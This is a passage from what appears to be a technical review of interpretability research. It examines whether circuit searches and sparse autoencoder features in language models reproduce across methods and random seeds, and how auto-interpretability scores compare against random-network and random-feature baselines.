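A model with E edges has C(E, s) different circuits of s edges, where C is the binomial coefficient. If C(E, s) exceeds K, the number of combinations, at least two circuits must fall into the same combination, and their scores differ by at most δ. These circuits give the same answer whenever the winning answer leads by more than 2δ. If the number of circuits per combination exceeds the number that overlap heavily with any given circuit, some matching pairs must share few edges.

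With 32,500 edges, there are about 10¹⁹³⁷ circuits of 1,000 edges. Suppose that ten steps per score are enough. The argument then works for up to about 1,900 scores, which could be the difference between two names on 1,900 prompts. It covers far less if the circuit has to match the model's whole output. GPT-2 small computes that output from 768 numbers, so even two prompts require 1,536 scores and a third is too many. (The proof itself uses a coarser graph, with one edge for each head or feed-forward block. GPT-2 small has only 156 of these, which is enough for about 45 scores.)

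The assumptions are more doubtful than the counting. Adding up separate contributions is a reasonable approximation for small changes, but these circuits leave out about 97% of the model's edges. The counting also shows only that two circuits agree, and they could both be wrong, so Chen and colleagues have to assume separately that the circuits' scores stay close to the full model's.

### Stricter targets and arbitrary choices

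An experiment also showed the effect of requiring circuits to match the model's whole output. Edge Pruning, another search method, normally looks for a circuit whose output distribution over the whole vocabulary is close to the model's. Chen and colleagues ran it with several seeds, then replaced this target with one that depends only on the task's answer. The lowest IoU between any two circuits fell from 0.340 to 0.064 on the Mary and John task, and from 0.344 to 0.109 on the code task.

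Chen and colleagues consider the higher agreement misleading, because matching the full distribution preserves edges that have little to do with the task. This is probably true of some edges, but matching the full distribution is also a harder test. A model's preference between two names is only one bit of information per prompt, so unsurprisingly many circuits can reproduce it. A researcher can therefore reduce the number of acceptable circuits by requiring them to reproduce more of the model's behaviour, but the resulting explanation covers more than the original task.

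Some of the disagreement comes from arbitrary choices. The search method ACDC removes an edge if doing so changes the output by less than a threshold. It usually goes through the attention heads of a layer in numerical order, though reordering them doesn't change the model's function. When Chen and colleagues shuffled the order and kept the threshold fixed, the resulting circuits had 353 edges on average, but only 174 edges appeared in every circuit. EAP, a method that ranks edges by their gradients, produced different circuits when only the names in the prompts changed.

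### Seventy-five circuits for copying a word

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, which shares an author with the study by Chen and colleagues, interprets this kind of variation differently. In its main task, a model has to copy a word. The prompt contains five unrelated words, a target word, ten more words, and then the first five again, so the correct next word is the target. The rule is the same whether the words are common or rare. The researchers used words from a single frequency band in each of four conditions and mixed the bands in a fifth. They ran ACDC on three sets of prompts per condition in each of five Pythia models, which had 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and obtained 75 circuits.

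The models at first seemed to handle rare and common words differently. In the four largest models, circuits for rare words had more edges than circuits for common words. Circuits from the same frequency band also overlapped more than circuits from different bands. The difference in intersection over union (IoU) was small, between 0.013 and 0.032, but statistically reliable in every model.

To test whether these structural differences mattered, the researchers started with the edges found in all five conditions and added those unique to one band. Edges specialized for rare words, for example, should improve accuracy mainly on rare words. In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own band and by 73.3 points on the others. Adding the same number of random edges raised it by one point. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81% to 97%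 of the gain on the band where ACDC had found the edges.

The remaining advantage for an edge's own band was 1.6 to 2.9 points. It disappeared when the researchers set the removed edges to zero instead of giving them values from a corrupted prompt. But with zeros, the added edges hardly improved accuracy on any band in the three largest models. That left little to compare, so the disappearance is not strong evidence that the advantage was an artefact.

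Edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. Edges that appeared in all five recovered much less, only 14% in the largest model. Repeated searches within a band produced three circuits. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the edges appeared in all three, yet each circuit worked about as well on the prompts used to find the others as on its own prompts.

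A method that always found circuits interchangeable would also give these results, so the researchers built a test case in which some circuits should not be interchangeable. They trained ten small transformers on prompts that began with one of two cues. One cue meant that the model should copy a word from the prompt, and the other meant that it should ignore the prompt and use a memorized table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, removing attention heads disrupted only copying, and removing feed-forward blocks disrupted only the use of the table. When the researchers searched these six models for circuits, those for the same rule had an average IoU of 0.789 and worked on each other's prompts. Circuits for different rules had an IoU of 0.211, and the edges unique to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

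The researchers repeated the main tests on subject–verb agreement. Band-specific edges again helped other bands almost as much as their own (94% to 99%), and the edges shared by most conditions again recovered nearly all the accuracy. But circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger, so that pattern seems specific to the copying task.

### How the test can enlarge the circuit

The same study shows that source-level evaluation, a common way of testing circuits, can hide these differences. It keeps every outgoing edge of a component if at least one of them is in the circuit, whereas edge-level evaluation keeps only the edges that the search selected. If a head has 200 outgoing edges and the circuit includes one, source-level evaluation also keeps the other 199.

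Source-level evaluation can make an inadequate circuit look excellent, because it correctly measures the accuracy of a much larger circuit than the one the researcher reports. In the largest Pythia model, the edges common to all five conditions were about 12% accurate at edge level and 97% accurate at source level, a difference of 85 percentage points. In the smallest model, the difference was 22 points.

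Source-level evaluation also gives the same result for any two circuits with the same sending components, even if their edges are very different. It would be especially uninformative for the two circuits that Chen and colleagues found for the Mary and John task, because each involved about 70% of GPT-2's components, and restoring all of those components' outgoing edges would restore much of the model.

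### Many mechanisms or many drawings of one

Chen and colleagues conclude that several different mechanisms for a task operate side by side in normal use. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* concludes that the search draws one computation in several ways. Both views predict that different circuits will pass the usual tests, but they make different predictions about what happens when we combine or remove circuits:

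| Test | Several independent mechanisms | One mechanism drawn several ways |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the edges that most circuits share | The task fails | The task still works |
| Remove one whole circuit from the model | Another circuit still does the task | The task fails |
| Remove all the edges that the circuits do not share | The task fails | The task still works |

The evidence on shared edges favours a single mechanism. In the Pythia models, the shared edges recovered nearly all of the circuits' performance, and in GPT-2, just 11 shared edges together were more than 90% accurate.

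When Chen and colleagues removed the 1,158-edge circuit from GPT-2, accuracy fell to 46.2%, slightly below chance, although 1,193 of the other circuit's 1,289 edges remained. If the two circuits were independent, the second should have continued to do the task. Either it depended heavily on the 96 edges it shared with the first, or the rest of the model interfered with it. This is weaker evidence against independence than it seems, because the completeness term steered the search toward circuits whose removal would break the task. A fairer test would remove only the edges that the first circuit doesn't share with the second.

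*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* acknowledges that its results don't rule out several independent pathways, and that only targeted removal of several circuits would provide specific evidence for them. Its transfer tests check whether different mechanisms process rare and common words. Two mechanisms that both ran on every prompt would pass those tests, and Chen and colleagues believe this is what happens.

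Another of its tests is weaker than it might seem. The researchers replaced the whole residual stream at the final word with its value from a prompt in another frequency band. In models above 70 million parameters, the output followed the other prompt at least 94% of the time. But this figure is for the layer where the swap worked best, which was always in the last fifth of the network. By then the stream may already contain the answer, in which case the swap would succeed however the model had found it.

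A stable core could also consist of general components that every task needs. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied six tasks in five models. Circuits made of attention heads and feed-forward blocks were highly consistent within a task, but removing another task's circuit reduced accuracy on a task about as much as removing its own circuit. Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific to their tasks but much less consistent. Agreement between repeated searches is therefore not enough to show that a circuit explains a particular task.

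Some evidence suggests that the core for the copying task contains more than general-purpose components. Earlier researchers had described attention heads that copy words by attending to the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. In the largest Pythia model, all 25 heads with this attention pattern were in the core common to all conditions.

Most of the variation in these experiments seems to come from different ways of describing a common core. That is reassuring about the model, but not about a single published circuit, because a researcher with only one circuit can't tell which of its edges would be missing from another. In the four largest Pythia models, 52% to 79% of the edges were missing from at least one other circuit for the same band.

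### Whether a task has one mechanism

A single circuit can also represent different mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed prompts from two unrelated tasks and searched for a single circuit. In Llama-3.1-8B, one mixture combined addition with questions about which object was in which box. Their measure of faithfulness is 1 if a circuit fully reproduces the model's preference for the right answer and 0 if it does no better than a fully ablated model.

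| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit for the mixture was as faithful as the separate circuits, although neither separate circuit worked on the other's task. In the mixture circuit, 28% of the edges appeared in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit, and 2% in neither. A researcher who thought of the mixture as one task could not have told from the faithfulness score that the circuit combined two mechanisms.

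Ordinary tasks may also be mixtures. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four standard tasks, such as prompts with three people instead of two, and found a circuit for each variant in up to three models. In 43 of 136 pairs, each circuit worked on the other variant's prompts. In 86 pairs only one did, and in 7 neither did. For example, a circuit in Qwen2.5-7B had a faithfulness of 0.93 on questions about the first object in a list, but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

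The seven pairs where both circuits failed are the best evidence of different mechanisms within a task. Where only one failed, the more general circuit may include the other's mechanism. Some failures may also occur because the search is unstable. Rai and colleagues allowed for chance variation in the test prompts, but not for how the results might vary if the search were run again on new prompts from the same variant.

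Edge overlap was again a poor guide to transfer. The median IoU was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that transferred in only one, and 0.45 for pairs that transferred in neither, so overlap alone could not have distinguished complete transfer from partial transfer.

Rai and colleagues propose grouping the prompts before searching for circuits. For each prompt, they estimated how much each edge contributed to the answer, then clustered prompts with similar patterns and found a circuit for each cluster. This separated unrelated tasks without using their labels. It also separated the variants in all seven pairs where neither variant's circuit had worked on the other's prompts. In four of these pairs, the new circuits clearly divided the variants between them, while random groups of prompts showed a boundary in two. For the remaining pairs, the clusters were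 not consistently better than random groups, so the method detects large differences in mechanism more reliably than subtle ones. The researchers also set the number of variants to look for within each task, which someone studying a new task would not know.

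## Retraining feature dictionaries with different random seeds

A circuit search selects from components that the network already has, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its features in training, starting from random directions. Researchers can therefore retrain an SAE on the same activations with a new seed and check which features reappear.

### Several dictionaries with the same loss

An SAE receives an activation vector h and computes

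z = σ(W_enc·h + b_enc), and ĥ = W_dec·z + b_dec

Each entry of z is the activation of one feature, and the corresponding column of W_dec is that feature's direction. The nonlinearity σ leaves most entries at zero. Training minimizes

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α·R(z)

averaged over many activation vectors. The first term is the reconstruction error, and R penalizes the use of many features. In a ReLU SAE, R is usually the sum of the activations, called an L1 penalty. A TopK SAE needs no penalty, because its σ keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero.

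Reordering the features doesn't change the loss, but this is harmless because we can match them up again afterwards. The loss also has many local minima, which is a more serious problem because different starting points can lead to different dictionaries. Even with a perfect optimizer, different runs could still sometimes produce different dictionaries.

Suppose a language model represents the months as 12 evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1, with January at 0 degrees and February at 30. Dictionary A has four features, which point at January, April, July and October. Dictionary B rotates these features by 45 degrees, so they point midway between February and March, May and June, August and September, and November and December. In A, February is 0.87 times the January feature plus 0.50 times the April feature. In B, it is 0.97 times the February–March feature plus 0.26 times the November–December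 feature. Both dictionaries reconstruct every month exactly with at most two active features, so a TopK SAE with k = 2 has a loss of zero with either one.

The two dictionaries recover the same plane but share no axis. Naming the features from their most active inputs would give four readable labels for each dictionary, but neither set would show that the model divides the year at those points. An L1 penalty would slightly favour A, whose activations sum to 1.24 on average, compared with 1.29 for B.

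### Matching features between runs

Researchers compare two dictionaries using the cosine similarity between feature directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Many-to-one matching pairs each feature in one dictionary with the closest feature in the other, so several features can share a match. One-to-one matching uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the pairing with the highest average similarity. If one dictionary has two nearly identical features for semicolons and the other has only one, many-to-one matching pairs both with that one feature, while one-to-one matching leaves one of them with a poor match.

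The choice of method makes little difference in practice. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found an intersection over union of 0.978 between the sets of matched features that the two methods produced.

The threshold for a match matters more. A common choice is a cosine of 0.7, which is far above chance, since the closest of 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.14. But 0.7 still allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees. Each feature in dictionary B has a cosine of 0.71 with its nearest neighbour in A, so every feature counts as recurring at a threshold of 0.7 and none does at 0.75. In three dimensions, some rotations leave every new axis with a cosine of at most 0.67 to any old one, so none would match even at 0.7. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the threshold, the share of recurring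 features fell for every type of SAE, but the ranking of the types stayed the same.

Some evidence suggests that 0.7 is a sensible choice. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, had a language model describe matched features from two runs and rate the similarity of the descriptions from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.3, while pairs between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1. Each average comes from only 20 pairs.

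### Estimates from 30% to 94%

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of TopK SAEs that differed only in their random seeds. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched those of the same feature in the other SAE with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The SAEs shared 30% of their features for a feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features per dictionary, and 42% for Pythia-160M, with about 33,000.

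They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia. About 35% of the features in a typical dictionary had no match in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42% chance of recurring in each run, only about 1% would have been missing from all eight. So the dictionaries seem to contain one group of features that recurs reliably and another that hardly ever does.

Many of the features without a match, which Paulo and Belrose call orphans, were easy to describe. One was active on definite articles and similar words in legal text, and its description scored 0.91 out of 1 at predicting where it was active. Its assigned partner in the other run, with a cosine similarity of 0.27, seemed to be about punctuation. Paulo and Belrose chose such examples for their high scores, and features shared by more runs scored better on average. Still, a researcher with only one dictionary would have had no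 reason to doubt the legal feature.

Earlier results suggested that features depend much less on the seed. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) compared SAEs from two seeds on GPT-2 small by plotting how close each feature was to its nearest counterpart, and concluded that ordinary SAEs were robust to the seed. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025), also using GPT-2, found that 94% of features had a match with similarity above 0.7 in another SAE of the same size.

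These results can all be correct. Braun and colleagues used ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, and Paulo and Belrose found that such SAEs depended less on the seed than TopK SAEs did, even at the same sparsity. One possible reason is that, as in the months example, the L1 penalty can differ between two dictionaries that are equally good under TopK. The earlier studies also compared only decoder directions, which is an easier test. Finally, an average can hide a minority of orphans. If 90% of features have a cosine of 0.98 with their counterparts and 10% have a cosine of 0.3, the average is still 0.91.

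Paulo and Belrose also point to the smaller dictionaries in earlier work. In their own experiments, overlap fell as the dictionary grew. But the main ordinary SAE that Braun and colleagues analyzed had about 26,000 features in use, not many fewer than the Pythia dictionaries, so size is probably not the main reason the two results differ.

Braun and colleagues found that one kind of SAE learned quite different features from different seeds. It was trained to preserve the model's final output instead of reconstructing the layer's activations. When they also trained it to reproduce the activations of later layers, the features became consistent again. Chen and colleagues similarly found that circuits agreed more when they had to match more of the model's behaviour.

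The number of features active at a time also has a large effect on stability across seeds. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026) reports that about 64% of features were stable with 64 active at a time, about 56% with 128, and almost none with 256. It also reports that more training data improved stability with 64 or 128 active features, but hardly at all with 256.

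Two studies disagree about which type of SAE is more stable. Song and colleagues found that on Pythia-160M, matched features had an average similarity of 0.80 for TopK SAEs, higher than for ReLU SAEs. Their ReLU dictionaries contained more features that were almost never active, and these features lower the average because training has barely moved them from their random starting points. Gerasimov and colleagues found ReLU SAEs far more stable, but they gave inactive features an extra training signal, which may explain some of the disagreement.

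### Features that change with dictionary size

Dictionary size is an arbitrary choice too, like the seed. Leask and colleagues trained SAEs with 768 to 98,304 features on one layer of GPT-2 small and compared them by moving features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. A feature that reduced the smaller SAE's reconstruction error carried information the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that increased the error carried information it already represented in another form.

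Of the 1,536 features in the larger dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart among the 768 features in the smaller one, including a feature active on the phrase "make sure". The smaller dictionary was therefore incomplete. But some features in the larger dictionary combined several features from the smaller one, so it was not simply a more complete version.

Leask and colleagues use coloured shapes to explain why a larger dictionary may combine features. A small dictionary might have three features for colours and three for shapes, while a larger one might have nine, one for each combination. If the directions for blue and square are perpendicular and have length 1, the small dictionary represents a blue square with two features, each with an activation of 1, for a total of 2. A single blue-square feature needs an activation of only √2, or about 1.41. Because the L1 penalty grows with total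 activation, it favours the combined feature even if the network represents colour and shape separately.

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" looks for features that combine simpler ones by training a second sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the feature directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features. The second SAE split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that a language model labelled as science, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. In a test with five options, a language model identified the original feature from descriptions of its parts 73% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. But the second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. Its dictionary is also learned, so training it with another seed might divide the Einstein feature differently.

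A dictionary can also be too large for its features to be consistent across runs. Song and colleagues generated data from 80 known features and trained SAEs with 160. Each SAE recovered the true features well, with an average similarity of 0.95, but the similarity between runs was only 0.77 because the extra features differed from run to run. Two whole dictionaries can therefore have low agreement even when both have found all the true features.

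### Ninety-six dictionaries for one layer

With only two runs, researchers can't distinguish a feature that recurs half the time from one that always recurs. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and 64 active at a time. All 96 saw the same data in the same order, so only the initial weights differed. For feature i in one SAE, they estimated the reappearance rate

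p̂ᵢ = (number of other SAEs with a match for feature i) / 95

using a cosine of at least 0.7 between decoder directions. The average was about 0.75. They called a feature stable if its rate was at least 0.95 and unstable if it was at most 0.05. Roughly half of the features were stable and 8% to 10% were unstable. Increasing the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens reduced the unstable share at first, but it levelled off at about 8%.

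Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of descriptions of unstable features and 11.3% of those of stable features, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% of the unstable descriptions and 32.0% of the stable ones. A typical unstable feature was active on words starting with "Tro", and a typical stable one on the phrase "no longer" and similar negations. In 88 of 100 cases, GPT-5 could tell from the descriptions alone whether a feature was stable.

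The researchers then tested how much each group mattered by setting its features to zero. Because unstable features were active less often, the researchers removed four times as many of them as stable features, testing each group separately. On average, the removed unstable features were active about 1.6 times as often in total as the removed stable ones. Yet removing them affected reconstruction only slightly and GPT-2's next-word predictions modestly, while removing the stable features did much more damage. The low frequency of unstable features therefore can't explain their small effect.

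### Legibility and stability

Gerasimov and colleagues also had a language model describe each feature and then predict from the description which of 14 new passages would activate it. Stable features were about 4.5 times as likely as unstable ones to get a perfect score. This is some of the best evidence that legibility is not just a product of the search, because the scoring used no information about other seeds.

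However, the relationship between score and stability is much weaker below a perfect score. Stable features outnumbered unstable ones by between five and six to one overall, and by 6.4 to one (6,547 to 1,020) among features with a score above 0.7. For features with a perfect score, the ratio was about 25 to one. Frequency may also explain part of the relationship, since the researchers adjusted for it when they removed features but not when they compared scores.

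### Reproducible subspaces

An unstable feature may fail to recur because nothing in the activations corresponds to it, or because another run produced different axes for the same region, as in the example of the months. Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence for the second explanation. The directions that best summarized the unstable features of one SAE summarized those of another nearly as well.

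The subspace is large, which makes that result less striking. By one measure, the unstable features occupied about 450 to 500 of the layer's 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for an equal number of stable features. Even a random subspace of 450 dimensions would capture about 59% of the squared length of a typical direction.

The researchers trained a classifier to recognize unstable features from their directions in one SAE, then applied it to SAEs from other seeds. Its F1 score, which combines the share of unstable features it found with the share of flagged features that were unstable, was around 0.7 both within and across seeds. Labelling every feature as unstable would have scored about 0.2. Unstable features therefore tend to point into the same regions in every run, even though their individual directions differ.

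To check whether shared regions could cause instability, the researchers built artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. SAEs found the 80 features almost every time, but features in the plane recurred only about 25% of the time. The plane was much more consistent between runs than expected by chance. Since the plane did contain definite features, a feature not recurring is not evidence that the network has no definite features there.

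In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) give a geometric reason to expect shared regions in language models. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found that days, temperatures, ages and colours lie along curved surfaces, with similar values close together. Moving an activation along one of these surfaces changed the model's output smoothly. An SAE can represent such a surface with a few features that together span it, or with many features that each cover a small patch. The SAEs they tested did a mixture of both. To represent years, most used some features for the last digit, which were active for every tenth year, and others for the decade.

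There are many equally good ways to cover a curve with patches, so Bhalla and colleagues expect different seeds to produce different but equally valid dictionaries. They warn that a single patch may seem meaningless or suggest a spurious meaning, so they recommend studying groups of features that tend to be active together or to exclude each other. They used this method to recover the surfaces for temperature and colour and to find a new one for uncertainty in scientific writing, but they consider it unreliable.

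This account fits the months better than it fits most of the unstable features in GPT-2. Fragments such as "Tro" don't lie on an obvious curve. They could still share a low-dimensional region for spelling, but Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown that every unstable feature arises this way.

### The price of stability

The simplest way to get more consistent features is to use a different type of SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types on the same layer of GPT-2. Explained variance is the share of variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces.

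| SAE type | Features active at a time | Explained variance | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| HierarchicalTopK (trained for several values of k at once) | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |

The more stable types of SAE reconstruct the activations less well, but part of the difference in stability remains when reconstruction is about equal. A ReLU SAE explained 0.856 of the variance and a TopK SAE explained 0.862, yet 76.4% of the ReLU SAE's features were stable, compared with 61.9% of the TopK SAE's. However, the ReLU SAE used nearly three times as many active features (91 versus 32).

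Pooling avoids most of this problem. Gerasimov and colleagues combined the features of many SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from the 16,384 that recurred most often. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as a standard TopK SAE. Its average description score rose from 0.818 to 0.850, while its scores on two tests of removing specific concepts fell slightly. The main drawback is that the method requires training several SAEs to produce one. Some features also became less stable during the further training, which suggests that unstable directions are useful for reconstruction.

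Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, restrict the features instead. They group an image model's activations into 32,000 clusters and require each feature to be close to a weighted average of the cluster centres. On DINOv2, the average similarity between runs was 0.93, compared with 0.54 for a TopK SAE, with almost the same explained variance. Gerasimov and colleagues could not get competitive reconstruction with this method on text.

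Some of that stability is built in, because the cluster centres are fixed before training and, in the published pseudocode, each feature starts exactly at one of them. If two runs use the same centres, their decoders start out identical, so high agreement after training is less informative than it would be with random starting points. A comparison with the directions an image classifier uses to recognize its classes is better evidence, because consistency alone would not make features resemble those directions. For the largest dictionaries on one classifier, the average similarity to these directions was 0.56 for the best archetypal version and 0.17 for TopK.

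In *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) put the features in a fixed order. Their training objective rewards good reconstruction from the first feature alone, from the first two, and so on, so the most useful features should come first. They prove that this recovers the true features in the right order if the data have a unique sparse description and training finds the best solution. On Gemma-2 2B, the early features were more consistent than those of a comparable method, but the later ones were less consistent, as were the features on average, and reconstruction was slightly worse. The theorem removes the ambiguity about order, which matching already handles. It doesn't apply to the months, because their sparse description is not unique.

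Song and colleagues argue that researchers should treat consistency as a basic requirement and report it routinely, ideally broken down by how often features are active. In their data, the average similarity between matched features rose from 0.51 for the rarest group to 0.96 for the most frequent. They answer the objection that a useful decomposition need not be unique by arguing that it is more useful if others can reproduce it. Barez and colleagues also recommend reporting stability across seeds alongside reconstruction loss, but note that this takes extra computation. It may be possible to estimate stability with less computation. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, six statistics from a single run ranked a stable feature above an unstable one about 87% of the time.

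### Artefacts that every run shares

Retraining with a new seed leaves the data, the loss and the dictionary size unchanged. If any of these pushes every run toward the same feature, the feature will recur whether or not the network uses it. For example, with an L1 penalty and a large enough dictionary, every seed could produce the same nine readable features, one for each combination of colour and shape, such as the blue square, even though the network only processes colour and shape separately.

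Starting from the same seed can have a similar effect. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that all the SAEs in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, started from the same seed. They suspect this is why other researchers found such good matches between features of neighbouring layers.

Checking whether features recur across seeds excludes some artefacts that are easy to describe. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features recurred, although many still had high description scores. To detect artefacts that do recur, researchers have to vary more than the seed. Leask and colleagues varied the dictionary size, and Wang and colleagues compared SAEs trained on two collections of text. A feature that recurs despite such changes is less likely to be an artefact of the method, but only an intervention on the network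 can show whether the network uses it.

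## Comparisons with random networks and random features

As Gerasimov and colleagues note, automated methods can produce plausible descriptions of features even when a network has random weights. A high legibility score is therefore hard to interpret unless we know what score the same procedure gives when there is nothing to find. In a null comparison, a researcher runs the same search and scoring on a system without the structure in question, and counts as evidence only the amount by which the original score exceeds this baseline. If descriptions score 0.85 on a trained network and 0.80 on a random one, only the difference of 0.05 is evidence that training made the features legible.

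The random baseline has to match the claim being tested, because a method can outperform one kind of baseline and not another. Randomizing a network's weights removes everything the network learned but leaves its architecture and the input text unchanged. Randomizing the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) leaves the trained network unchanged and removes only what the SAE learned about it.

### How auto-interpretability scoring works

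Most scoring pipelines follow roughly the same steps:

1. Run the network on a large collection of text and record where each feature is active.
2. Take a random sample of features, leaving out those that are almost never active.
3. For each feature, show a language model the passages where it is most active and ask for a short description.
4. Collect new passages, some that activate the feature and some that don't.
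5. Give a second language model the description and have it predict which passages activate the feature. The score measures how well its predictions match the recorded activations.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) sampled 200 features per SAE and wrote each description from up to 15 passages. They tested each description on 50 passages that activated the feature and 50 random ones that did not, so guessing would score 0.5. In a variant called fuzzing, individual words in the passages are marked, and the second model judges whether those words activate the feature. In an older and much more expensive method, the model predicts the strength of every activation. EleutherAI, a research group that published an open-source pipeline, estimated that describing 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost about $1,300 with an open model, compared with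 about $200,000 for earlier methods.

A feature can do well on this test without the network having computed anything. Suppose a network only assigns each word a random vector and passes it on. A feature that points along the vector for "copper" is active only on that word, so the description "the word copper" gets a perfect score. The feature captures a regularity in the text, where the same word recurs. Using random passages in step 4 also makes the test easier. If a feature is active on a few words in contracts, the description "legal language" may separate contracts from random passages, even though it doesn't identify those words.

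The procedure uses only the SAE's encoder, which determines when a feature is active. It ignores the direction the feature adds to the reconstruction and any effect on the network's output. A low score is also ambiguous because it can reflect either a poor description or a feature that is hard to interpret. Paulo and Belrose (2026) point out in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* that the usual method makes it difficult to separate the two.

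### SAEs trained on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with four altered versions:

| Version | What they changed |
|---|---|
| Re-randomized, including embeddings | Replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance |
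| Re-randomized, excluding embeddings | Did the same, but kept the trained word embeddings and output matrix |
| Step 0 | Used the weights from before Pythia's training began |
| Noise control | Kept the trained weights, but gave each occurrence of a word a new random vector |

Fuzzing was used to score 100 features per SAE. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. The SAEs also reconstructed the random networks' activations about as well as the trained networks'.

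The trained and random models did differ in how many different words activated a feature. Heap and colleagues measured this by the entropy of a feature's activation across words, which is zero if all the activation falls on one word and three bits if it is spread evenly over eight. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as we would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not rise like this. High entropy alone does not indicate quality, however, because the noise control also had it in every layer.

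Single-word features can survive random weights. If an activation is x = Dz, where only a few entries of z are nonzero, then multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but leaves z the same, so an SAE may still find the features. Random networks may also create sparse structure. In small experiments, the outputs of a random two-layer network were almost as easy to describe sparsely when its inputs were pure noise as when they had sparse structure. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

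They also acknowledge that an SAE's description of a random network might be faithful, since passing on information about the input is a simple computation. The description "the word copper" could be true of a trained network too. A score that doesn't beat the null is no evidence of learning, but the description may still be correct.

Replies to an earlier version of the paper mostly blamed the scoring. In the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter noted that single-word features are the easiest to describe, and that all three of the paper's sampled features from random models were of this kind. The discussion also quotes a 2023 Anthropic study in which researchers found single-word features in a one-layer model with random weights but could not make much sense of the other features. This objection is compatible with the paper's conclusion,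 because Heap and colleagues claim only that average scores fail to show that SAEs learn something from trained models, not that SAEs learn nothing from them.

Other procedures do separate trained from random networks. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features in a model's own coordinates, without training an SAE. The average detection score was 0.801 for Qwen 3.5-4B and 0.608 for the same architecture with random weights, and the gaps for Gemma 3-4B and Mistral 7B were similar. Unsupervised searches of the three random models produced one feature in 600 attempts. It was active on "widely", "itched", "installed", "EqualTo" and "adding", which have no obvious connection. The control used only one random seed, but the gaps are large.

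### Random features in a trained network

Korznikov and colleagues randomized the SAE instead of the network. They first used artificial data with known features to check whether good reconstruction implies that an SAE has found the right features. Each data point combined about 20 of 3,200 features in a space of 100 dimensions. Some features were common and others extremely rare. The SAEs had the correct number of features and the correct sparsity.

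All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones. TopK recovered 43%. Differences in how often features occur explain much of the gap between variance explained and features recovered. The most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all activations, so an SAE can reconstruct well while missing nearly all the others. However, the same three types also failed when all features were equally common. They explained about 67% of the variance, but BatchTopK recovered only three of 3,200 features, counting a cosine above 0.8 as recovery. TopK recovered 99.9%, so it was possible to recover the features.

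For real activations, where no one knows the true features, they built three baselines. Each fixes part of the SAE at its random starting values and trains the rest as usual. The scores are for BatchTopK SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B:

| SAE | Fixed at random | Learned | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
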